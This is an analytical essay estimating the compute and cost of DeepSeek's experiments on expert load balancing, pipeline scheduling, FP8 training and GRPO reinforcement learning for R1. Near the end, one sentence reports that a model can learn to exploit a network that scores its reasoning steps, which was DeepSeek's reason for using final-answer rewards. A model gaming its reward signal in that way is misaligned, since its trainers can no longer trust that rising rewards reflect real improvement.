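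Whether the 16-billion-parameter run belongs in the total is debatable, because DeepSeek released that model to the public, so the run was partly an experiment and partly the final training run of a product. Without it, the total falls to about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek also planned to finish and release the 145-billion-parameter model, so even that run looks like the early part of a product's training.

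The dense models pose the opposite problem. By the rule of six, the dense 7-billion-parameter model took 8.3 × 10²² FLOP, and training the 67-billion-parameter model on 245 billion tokens took 9.9 × 10²². Together that is one and a half times Barnett's whole total, so his total cannot include them. Leaving them out is probably right, because DeepSeek had trained both models for release and could take the 67-billion-parameter results from a snapshot partway through training. But a newcomer without such models would have had to train them or do without the comparisons, so the compute needed for a convincing test depends on what a developer already has.

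### Balancing the load with a bias

An MoE model can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, which makes the router even more likely to choose them, while the others learn little. Uneven loads also slow the model down, because developers place the experts on different GPUs and every GPU has to wait for the one with the busiest experts.

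The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the model tries to minimise along with its prediction errors. It has the form

penalty = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is proportional to the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is that expert's average score, and α sets the strength. The penalty falls when tokens spread out. However, it also pulls the model's parameters away from the values that would predict text best. A weak penalty leaves the load uneven, and a strong one makes the model worse.

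Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a simpler method that DeepSeek then used in V3. Each expert gets a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but still weights their outputs by the original scores. After each training step, the software counts the tokens each expert received and updates the bias:

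bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ × sign(average load − load of expert i)

At each step, the method lowers an expert's bias by γ if it received too many tokens and raises it by γ if it received too few. In V3, γ is 0.001 and scores range from 0 to 1. If an overloaded expert outscores another by 0.60 to 0.58 for some token, that token will go to the other expert after about 20 steps of lowering the first one's bias. The method adds no penalty to the training objective, so it doesn't distort what the model learns from the text.

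Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion. At the smaller size, the busiest expert received 72 percent more tokens than average with the auxiliary loss, but only 4 percent more with the bias. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 at the smaller size and from 7.97 to 7.92 at the larger.

The team used the 1-billion-parameter model to compare three values of γ, an update proportional to the imbalance, and a bias that multiplies the score instead of adding to it. It then used the best settings unchanged in the 3-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek also used the best γ from the 1-billion-parameter trials for most of the training of V3, a model 671 times as large.

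Wang and colleagues also tested a rival method, in which each expert chooses its tokens. This balances the load perfectly, but a later token can affect which experts process an earlier one, so the model can learn to infer the next token from the routing. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the loss dropped abnormally by about 10 percent under conditions that made this leak easy to exploit. When they shuffled the tokens to make it harder, much of that drop disappeared. Without this check, the drop might have been mistaken for a major improvement.

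The 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP that Barnett counts for this paper would cost about $4,500. The four later runs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* would together cost about $300,000. In those runs, DeepSeek trained two models at each of two sizes, one with the auxiliary loss and one with the bias.

| Test | 16B, auxiliary loss | 16B, bias | 229B, auxiliary loss | 229B, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
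| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 | 29.6 | 70.7 | 74.5 |

The bias helped on most tests at both sizes. The gains in programming and mathematics were larger in the big models, although with one run per method some of the difference may be chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so six points is about ten problems.

These expensive runs confirmed that the method works, but DeepSeek learned why from cheaper ones. Its original auxiliary loss balanced the load within each text, while the bias balances it over a whole batch of texts, which leaves experts free to specialise in, say, mathematics. DeepSeek also tried an auxiliary loss that works on whole batches. In 1-billion-parameter models, the loss on held-out text was 2.258 with the original auxiliary loss, and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide auxiliary loss. The pattern was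 the same in 3-billion-parameter models. So the gain seems to come from balancing over larger groups of text rather than from dropping the auxiliary loss, although the method's name suggests the latter. If these models trained on as many tokens as those of Wang and colleagues, the comparison cost only a few thousand dollars.

V3 keeps a very weak penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same combination.

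Load in the earliest layers has remained difficult to balance. Dai and colleagues found that it took especially long to even out in the first layer, so they made that layer dense, and V3's first three layers are dense. The V4 models use experts there too, but a fixed rule assigns them according to the token's identity. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that the training algorithm can make the problem worse. Muon also caused trouble for MLA at Zhipu. In both cases, a component that had passed its tests needed another check when developers changed something else.

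### Work that needs connected GPUs

Some of the work behind V3's MoE layers hardly shows up in a FLOP count. V3 spreads the 256 routed experts of each MoE layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so at every such layer each token's vector has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the arithmetic. If the GPUs had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

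DeepSeek's answer was a schedule called DualPipe. It builds on pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. V3 uses 16 groups. DualPipe feeds small batches of text into both ends of this pipeline, so a GPU usually has one batch's forward pass and another's backward pass to work on. It divides both passes into short stages of arithmetic and communication, so that the GPU computes on one batch while vectors from the other are travelling.

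Pipelines also have gaps at the start and end of each training step, when some groups have nothing to do yet or have already finished. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for the length of these gaps. Suppose a forward pass through one group takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, one of which is spent on the parameters' gradients. A standard schedule then leaves each GPU idle for 45 units per step, the earlier Zero Bubble method for 15, and DualPipe for 14. Because DualPipe saves only one unit over Zero Bubble, its main benefit for V3 is that it hides the communication. It also requires each GPU to store two copies of its share of the parameters.

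Since a schedule changes only the timing of the arithmetic, testing it doesn't take a full training run. One V3 training step processes about 63 million tokens and takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 20 seconds on the 2,048-GPU cluster. A hundred steps would take just over half an hour and cost about $2,300, less than one hundredth of the cost of the published MLA experiments.

A small team can invent a schedule, but it can't easily find out how the schedule performs on thousands of GPUs. Testing V3's layout, with 16 groups of 64 GPUs, takes 1,024 GPUs, half the cluster, linked by a fast network. The chips alone would cost about $31 million. A developer could rent them for a few hours instead, if a cloud provider had a suitable network, but engineers have to repeat such tests many times as they find and fix problems. Early versions of a schedule need less hardware. In Barnett's catalogue, the chips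 used for the Zero Bubble paper total about 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of only five H100s. His figure for a 2021 method that combines several kinds of parallelism is almost a hundred times as high.

DeepSeek also adapted the router to its network. Links inside one of its servers carry about 160 gigabytes a second, and links between servers about 50. If several of a token's experts are in the same server, the software sends the token's vector there once and copies it over the faster internal links. Traffic between servers therefore depends on how many servers a token is sent to, not how many experts it uses. Eight experts chosen at random would be spread over 5.3 of the eight servers on average, but V3 limits each token to four servers. The router ranks the servers by the sum of their two highest expert scores for that token, keeps the top four, and picks the eight experts from those.

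Unlike DualPipe, this limit changes the model, because it can keep a token from using an expert that the router would otherwise have chosen. Testing it properly takes training runs as well as a cluster. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek checked the accuracy of such techniques extensively on small models, did minimal tuning at large scale, and then combined everything in a single full run. They give no compute figure for the tests of the routing limit, so any total based on published experiments omits them.

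The limit was also temporary. *DeepSeek-V4* describes models that drop it and rely on a redesigned way of dividing the work among GPUs. Fine-grained experts have lasted through several generations of DeepSeek's models, but some of the engineering that made them practical has to be redone and retested on a large cluster when the model or hardware changes.

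## FP8 training: kernel tests and trillion-token comparisons

Fine-grained experts reduce the number of operations V3 needs for each token. FP8 training does most of those operations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. The shorter numbers also reduce memory use and network traffic, which helps because V3 constantly sends tokens between GPUs.

FP8 speeds up a whole training run by less than a factor of two, because some of the work stays in 16 bits and converting numbers between formats takes time. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of 34 percent for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and 18 percent for one with 1.5 billion. If V3 also sped up by 34 percent, FP8 saved about 900,000 GPU-hours of pre-training, worth $1.8 million.

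### How one outlier spoils its neighbours

DeepSeek's 8-bit format, E4M3, can represent numbers only up to 448, while BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, goes above 10³⁸. E4M3 has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the binary digits after the leading 1. Three digits allow only eight values from one power of two up to the next, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6 percent. Below 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), the values are a fixed 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) apart, so the relative error grows quickly as numbers get smaller.

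To fit numbers into this range, the software multiplies a group of them by a common scale, s, and rounds the results. It divides by s later to recover the originals. The scale turns the largest number in the group into 448:

s = 448 / (largest absolute value in the group)

Suppose a group contains 0.001, 0.003, 0.010 and an outlier of 896. The scale is then 448 / 896 = 0.5. Without the outlier it would be 448 / 0.010 = 44,800.

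| Original | Stored, with outlier | Recovered | Stored, without outlier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0.00098 |
| 0.003 | 0.00195 | 0.0039 | 128 | 0.00286 |
| 0.010 | 0.00586 | 0.0117 | 448 | 0.0100 |

The outlier turns the smallest number into zero and makes the other two 30 and 17 percent too large. Without it, no error exceeds 5 percent.

This outlier is deliberately extreme. A number rounds to zero only if it is less than about 1/459,000 of the largest in its group, though it can start to lose accuracy below about 1/29,000. Such ratios are more likely in large groups, and older FP8 systems used a single scale for a whole matrix. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with V3's 7,168 numbers per token, 29 million numbers would share one scale.

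### Smaller groups and more careful sums

DeepSeek's main remedy was to make the groups much smaller. For activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, a group is a tile of 128 numbers from one token. Each token has 56 of these groups, each with its own scale, so an outlier can affect at most 127 other numbers. For the model's weights, a group is a 128 × 128 block of weights.

Numbers in a small group usually span a narrower range, so DeepSeek could use the E4M3 format throughout. Earlier systems often switched to E5M2 for the backward pass. E5M2 has one more bit for the exponent and one fewer for the digits, so it covers a wider range with less precision.

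Mishra, Stosic and colleagues at Nvidia later tested this choice in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), with groups of only 32 numbers. The two formats worked about equally well for gradients in a model with 843 million parameters, but E5M2 made predictions substantially worse in one with 8 billion. By the rule of six, the smaller run would cost about $8,000 at V3's speed and the larger one $78,000. A team that could afford only the smaller run would have had no reason to prefer DeepSeek's format.

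DeepSeek also had to change how the GPU adds up products. Each number in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products, which the GPU's tensor cores (its units for multiplying matrices) calculate and add. On the H800 they keep the running sum with limited precision. DeepSeek therefore has them add only 128 products at a time:

output = t₁(p₁ + … + p₁₂₈) + t₂(p₁₂₉ + … + p₂₅₆) + …

Here each p is a product of two 8-bit numbers, and each t undoes the scaling of one activation tile and one weight block. After every 128 products, the GPU moves the partial sum to its general-purpose units, multiplies it by t and adds it to a 32-bit total. Rescaling and 32-bit addition both happen every 128 products, so a single transfer serves both. While some threads do this, others keep the tensor cores busy. In DeepSeek's tests, 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision noticeably without slowing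 the GPU much.

DeepSeek kept V3's embeddings, output layer, router, normalisation and core attention arithmetic in 16 or 32 bits instead of FP8. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because a training step often changes a parameter by too little to show up in an 8-bit number. It stored the activations that come out of attention in a separate 12-bit format. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek chose these exceptions "after careful investigations". It published no figures for how much compute those investigations used.

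### A test that takes less than a millisecond

The GPU's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, and DeepSeek measured the resulting error with a kernel test. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices for which each output was a sum of 4,096 products, and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2 percent.

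With 14 bits, a running sum near 1,000 can change only in steps of 0.0625. The tensor cores cut off anything smaller, so a product of 0.05 adds nothing. A thousand such products should raise the sum by 50 but would leave it unchanged.

If both matrices were 4,096 × 4,096, one multiplication took

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP,

or 0.4 milliseconds at V3's training speed. A million of them would take about seven minutes on one GPU and cost 22 cents.

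Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, confirmed the limit at the University of Leeds. They had an H100 add 1 and two copies of a tiny number, and increased the tiny number until the sum came out right. That happened at 2⁻¹³, which means that the chip keeps 13 binary digits after the leading one. (DeepSeek's 14 bits presumably include the leading digit.)

A test like this needs very little compute but a lot of knowledge about the chip. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one of the H100's instructions for multiplying 8-bit numbers first converts them to 16 bits and then adds the products much more precisely. An engineer who tested only that instruction would have missed the problem.

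### Two comparisons of about a trillion tokens

DeepSeek compared models trained in FP8 with models trained in BF16 to test whether a 2 percent error in some sums harms a model over months of training, which a kernel test can't show. Appendix B of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes these comparisons for models with about 16 billion and 230 billion total parameters. The appendix doesn't give their active parameters, but models of the same sizes in the report's other experiments had 2.4 billion and 20.9 billion.

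| FP8 run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Cost at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10²² | $31,000 |
| Large | 20.9 billion | about 0.9 trillion | 1.13 × 10²³ | $183,000 |
| Total | | | 1.32 × 10²³ | $214,000 |

Barnett's catalogue has no entry for these runs, although they used almost as much compute as the published MLA experiments. (As before, the rule of six omits some attention arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V2, which is about the size of the large model here, while the rule gives 125 billion.)

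The BF16 models took the same number of FLOP, which doubles the total to 2.6 × 10²³, or 8 percent of V3's pre-training. They probably took more GPU-hours, because BF16 is slower. If FP8 was 34 percent faster, the BF16 runs cost about $290,000 and the whole comparison about $500,000. That is a lot for one test, but much less than the $1.8 million the same speed-up would have saved on V3 alone.

The FP8 comparison may have added less to DeepSeek's research compute, because one BF16 run can serve as the baseline for several experiments. Its small model was the same size and trained on the same number of tokens as the small models in the multi-token prediction and load-balancing experiments. Those two experiments didn't share a small baseline, since their four small models all have different MMLU scores, but either could have shared one with the FP8 comparison. At the large size, DeepSeek could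 have used a snapshot of the 0.9-trillion-token BF16 run as a baseline, taken at 540 or 578 billion tokens to match the lengths of the other experiments. If DeepSeek shared both the small and large baselines, the FP8 comparison added only 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### What a loss gap of 0.25 percent means

At both sizes, the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss in BF16. DeepSeek considers this well within the range of training randomness. That's plausible, but 0.25 percent isn't obviously negligible, since DeepSeek presents a reduction of only 0.22 percent in the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model as an advantage of its new load-balancing method. The appendix also compares only losses, and the mixture-of-experts trials showed that a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in test scores.

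Later evidence makes a serious hidden loss of quality from FP8 training unlikely. Mishra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a related 8-bit format on 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than V3's training data. Its perplexity stayed within 0.5 percent of the BF16 model's, and it matched that model's scores on MMLU and nine reasoning tests. By the rule of six, each of these two runs took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much as DeepSeek's two FP8 runs combined.

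### Runs that failed, and how late they can fail

Appendix B also describes a failed attempt to avoid converting the same data twice. The forward pass needs activation tiles that run along a token's numbers, while the backward pass needs tiles that run across tokens. Square blocks of 128 × 128, like those for the weights, would remove the need for a second conversion. When DeepSeek tried them in the part of the backward pass that carries gradients from layer to layer, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged, so its loss stopped falling and training broke down. DeepSeek suspects that this happened because gradients differ greatly in size between tokens. A square block gives 128 tokens the same scale, so one token with large gradients can reduce the precision of the others.

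The failed run lasted about 300 billion tokens, so it took roughly 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost $7,000, which is cheap compared with the successful tests.

Zhao and colleagues mention another idea that DeepSeek tested, an 8-bit format based on logarithms for data sent between GPUs. In dense models with about 7 billion parameters, it gave better training accuracy than either FP8 format. DeepSeek dropped it because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100 percent to the communication time. Zhao and colleagues don't say how long these models were trained, or whether this was before V3. Training one of them would have cost about $7,000 per 100 billion tokens.

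Long tests are necessary because FP8 can fail late. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used FP8 even for the core arithmetic of attention, which is harder than what DeepSeek attempted. In their tests, standard models based on Llama 3 diverged after 0.7 billion tokens at 390 million parameters, 1.1 billion tokens at 1.5 billion parameters, and 6.6 billion tokens at 8 billion parameters. They also cite an earlier FP8 run that kept attention in 16 bits, where a 7-billion-parameter model diverged only after about 200 billion tokens.

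A bad method may fail quickly in a small model, but a large model that trains well for a few billion tokens may still fail later. DeepSeek's trillion-token runs reduced the risk of late failure but did not remove it, since V3 trained for 16 times as many tokens as the large test model.

Better measurements could replace some of this compute. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tracked kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. In one failed run, the loss clearly diverged at around 15 billion tokens, but kurtosis in the attention layers had been rising abnormally since about 3 billion. A team tracking kurtosis could have stopped the run after about a fifth of the compute it took for the loss to diverge.

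### FP8 research before and after V3

Earlier research had already shown that 8-bit training was possible. DeepSeek cites several papers, and Barnett estimates the compute behind three of them. FP8-LM, from 2023, used 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $175,000 at V3's speed. A 2022 paper on 8-bit number formats used 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and LLM.int8(), a 2022 method for running finished models in 8 bits, used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

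So others had already published experiments that used almost as much compute as DeepSeek's own two FP8 runs. DeepSeek changed much of the method, including FP8-LM's use of one scale per matrix and of E5M2 for gradients. But the earlier results gave DeepSeek a working approach to improve and some confidence that the effort would be worthwhile.

Academic groups have since done useful FP8 research with far less compute. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, redesigned the model to produce fewer outliers, which let them use FP8 for attention as well. Their 8-billion-parameter models trained 35 to 40 percent faster than a standard model in BF16. At 1.5 billion parameters, their best design averaged 47.1 on nine tests, compared with 46.1 for the standard model.

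| Experiments | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Runs that diverged | 886 |
| Standard models in BF16 | 1,395 |
| New designs | 11,162 |
| Total | 13,443 |

This total is about an eighth of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek's two FP8 runs, on GPUs of the same generation, and would cost $27,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Diverged runs account for 7 percent of it, partly because they can stop early. The total leaves out what the group calls numerous preliminary experiments.

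Their smaller budget limited how far they could test the idea. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens but, citing limited compute, stopped at 20 billion tokens for each of their 8-billion-parameter models. One of the 8-billion-parameter runs took about 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek's large FP8 run. Because FP8 training can fail late in a run, a company would want a longer test before it trained an expensive model this way.

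Another way to save compute is to start from a finished model. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) describes further training of two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens each. The two runs together took about 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $13,000 at V3's speed. These runs can't show whether the same method would have worked from the start of training.

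### What newer chips changed

Much of DeepSeek's work went into making up for the H800's weaknesses, and Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, removes some of them. Blackwell's tensor cores directly support MXFP8, a format in which every 32 numbers share a scale. The cores apply the scales themselves, so software no longer has to move partial sums elsewhere for scaling. Khattak and Mikaitis also found that the Blackwell B200 keeps 25 binary digits when it adds 8-bit products, compared with the H100's 13. Zhang (2026) points out in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* that nobody seems to have published this measurement for the instruction MXFP8 uses.

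DeepSeek's method is still used on older chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) recommends it for the chip generation that includes the H800 and names MiniMax-M2 and Ling-2.0 as other models trained with it. MXFP8 is the default on the newer Blackwell chips.

Experiments are still necessary on better hardware. MXFP8 scales must be powers of two, and the published standard effectively rounds them in a direction that can push the largest numbers out of range. Mishra and colleagues found that this disturbed training and that rounding the other way fixed it. An 843-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens was enough to show the problem, at about $2,500 per run.

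Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty: one program generates answers and another trains the model on them, and the two may round the same weights differently. Zhang cites a 688-billion-parameter model whose training collapsed when the training program used MXFP8 and the generating program used blocks like DeepSeek's. In his own tests on Blackwell chips, he found seven faults in transferring weights between the programs, five of which produced no error message.

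Researchers have moved on to 4-bit numbers. During post-training, DeepSeek trains its V4 models to work with 4-bit expert weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the software can convert these weights to FP8 without loss, so DeepSeek could reuse its FP8 training system unchanged.

Pre-training in 4 bits is at an earlier stage. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) tests it in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The researchers used A800 chips, which lack 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so they simulated the rounding in software. The simulation was so slow that they gave the FP4 run twice as many GPUs as the BF16 run. Simulation can show how 4-bit rounding affects accuracy, but measuring the speedup requires a chip that supports the format.

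## GRPO: a cheap algorithm that needed an expensive base model

MLA, fine-grained experts and FP8 made V3 cheaper to run or to train. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) describes earlier experiments with GRPO on a much smaller model, which took very little compute. R1 took far more, most of it to train the V3 base model.

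### Rewards for answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. In R1's training, a mathematical answer got a reward of 1 if it matched the known result and 0 if it didn't, so nobody had to grade the reasoning.

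How much a reward of 1 should change the model, though, depends on how often the model already solves the question. A right answer is worth reinforcing strongly if the model usually gets the question wrong, but not if it almost always gets it right. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, the reward the model could expect on that question. Researchers call the difference the advantage.

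The standard algorithm for language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts the final reward after every token. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it needs a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the end of the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, adds that long reasoning makes the reward harder to predict, because the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

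### How GRPO replaces the critic

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

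| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

When all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

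Training then adjusts the probability of each token. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

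If ε is 0.2 and a token in the right answer had a probability of 0.30, raising it to 0.36 lifts the first term from 1.73 to 2.08. Raising it further gains nothing, because the clip holds the term at 2.08. If the token was in a wrong answer instead, lowering its probability below 0.24 gains nothing either. The clip stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

The right settings vary widely. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so a token's probability could rise to 11 times its previous value before clipping took effect. A lower value cut off updates for many tokens and made the model worse.

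DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with a common default for the setting that controls how much it relies on its critic, but came close to GRPO once DeepSeek tuned that setting. So GRPO's main benefit is probably avoiding the critic and the tuning, rather than producing a better model.

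### A main run worth about $1,300

For their main experiment, Shao and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters and about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. One pass through the questions therefore produced at most

144,000 × 64 × 1,024 ≈ 9.4 billion tokens.

The rule of six covers only the training step. Writing an answer takes another two operations per parameter and token. The reference copy and a reward model, which scored the answers, each had to read it as well, at two operations each. That makes twelve:

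12 × 7 billion × 9.4 billion ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 0.02 percent of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's training speed, it would take 650 GPU-hours and cost $1,300. A critic of the same size would have added at least six operations per parameter per token, so GRPO saved about a third of the arithmetic.

Many answers must have ended before the length limit, which makes the estimate too high, but it would be too low if training made more than one pass through the questions. Even ten passes with full-length answers would take only a quarter of a percent of the compute used for V3's pre-training.

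The run raised the model's score on MATH from 46.8 to 51.7 percent and on GSM8K, a set of school problems, from 82.9 to 88.2. It also raised the score on CMATH, a Chinese test, from 84.6 to 88.8, although all the training questions were in English.

Shao and colleagues compared several training methods on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. By the same count, one pass through the questions at this size takes at most 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $240. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct answers, worked better when the answers came from the current version of the model than when they all came from the starting version. This difference appeared only later in training. GRPO did better than both variants, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its penalising wrong answers and adjusting the strength of each update to the reward.

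They also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. This worked better, but DeepSeek dropped it for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, steps are hard to define and to check, and a model can learn to exploit a network that scores them. In DeepSeek's large-scale experiments, the benefit was too small to justify the extra compute. The small trials thus led DeepSeek to a good algorithm but not to the type of reward it used for R1.

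### The cost of the mathematical base model

The 7-billion-parameter model was already good at mathematics before GRPO. DeepSeek had continued pre-training a code model on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. By the rule of six, this additional training took 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost $34,000 at V3's speed, about 27 times as much as the GRPO run.

Shao and colleagues also ran experiments to choose the data. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on different mathematical collections for 150 billion tokens each, tested whether training on code first helped, and found that research papers, which such collections often include, had no clear benefit. The published experiments used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in total, slightly more than the continued pre-training. Together, the experiments and the continued pre-training took over 50 times as much compute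 as the main GRPO run.

Continued pre-training also contributed more to the result than GRPO did. The original coding model solved 12.5 percent of the MATH problems. Continued pre-training raised this to 36.2 percent, fine-tuning on worked solutions to 46.8, and GRPO to 51.7. The test formats differed somewhat between stages, so the gains aren't exactly comparable, but GRPO's was clearly the smallest.

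Shao and colleagues had the models answer each question many times to see what GRPO had changed. After GRPO, the most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. They concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give right answers it could already find, and had not added fundamental abilities. This may not hold for longer training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a later project, ProRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked.

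### What the $294,000 for R1 covers

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but didn't disclose its training cost until September, when *Nature* published the research. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) refers readers to a supplement for the cost. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes the cost table, which assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour, as the V3 table does.

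| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, directly on V3's base model. Training used 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or the 101,000 GPU-hours in the table. It ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Each of the resulting 5.3 million answers took about 69 seconds of one GPU's time, which cost about 4 cents. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

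R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. The reinforcement learning ran for about 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs.

A GPU performs fewer FLOP per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. R1 later averaged about 8,800 tokens per problem on a set of competition questions. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens during training, the run took roughly 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would have needed 13,000 GPU-hours at V3's pre-training speed. Some of the difference between that figure and the GPU-hours actually used comes from attention arithmetic, which this count omits. Much of the rest probably comes from generating text one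 token at a time and waiting for the longest answers to finish. The $1,300 estimate for the DeepSeekMath run may therefore be several times too low, even if its FLOP count is right.

For the same reason, R1-Zero's share of the compute depends on the unit. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 percent of V3's pre-training in GPU-hours, but it was probably below 1 percent in FLOP.

The biggest omission from the $294,000 is the V3 base model, whose pre-training and context extension cost about $5.6 million at the same hourly price. R1's training adds only about 5 percent to that. The table also excludes the experiments before R1. DeepSeek first experimented with a model of about 30 billion parameters on older A100 chips, and scaled up after promising results. It also tried step-by-step rewards and a search method like that of the Go program AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough. *DeepSeek-R1*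 gives no compute figures for these experiments.

At least one excluded experiment was large. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step. This may be the 30-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek ran on A100s. Qwen2.5-32B uses 32 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so if its answers were about as long as R1-Zero's, the experiment took over four fifths as much arithmetic as training R1-Zero.

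### Why small models failed

DeepSeek began its work on reasoning with a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and they started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Using GRPO to train long reasoning worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It therefore looks like a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit is small or absent in small models and grows with compute.

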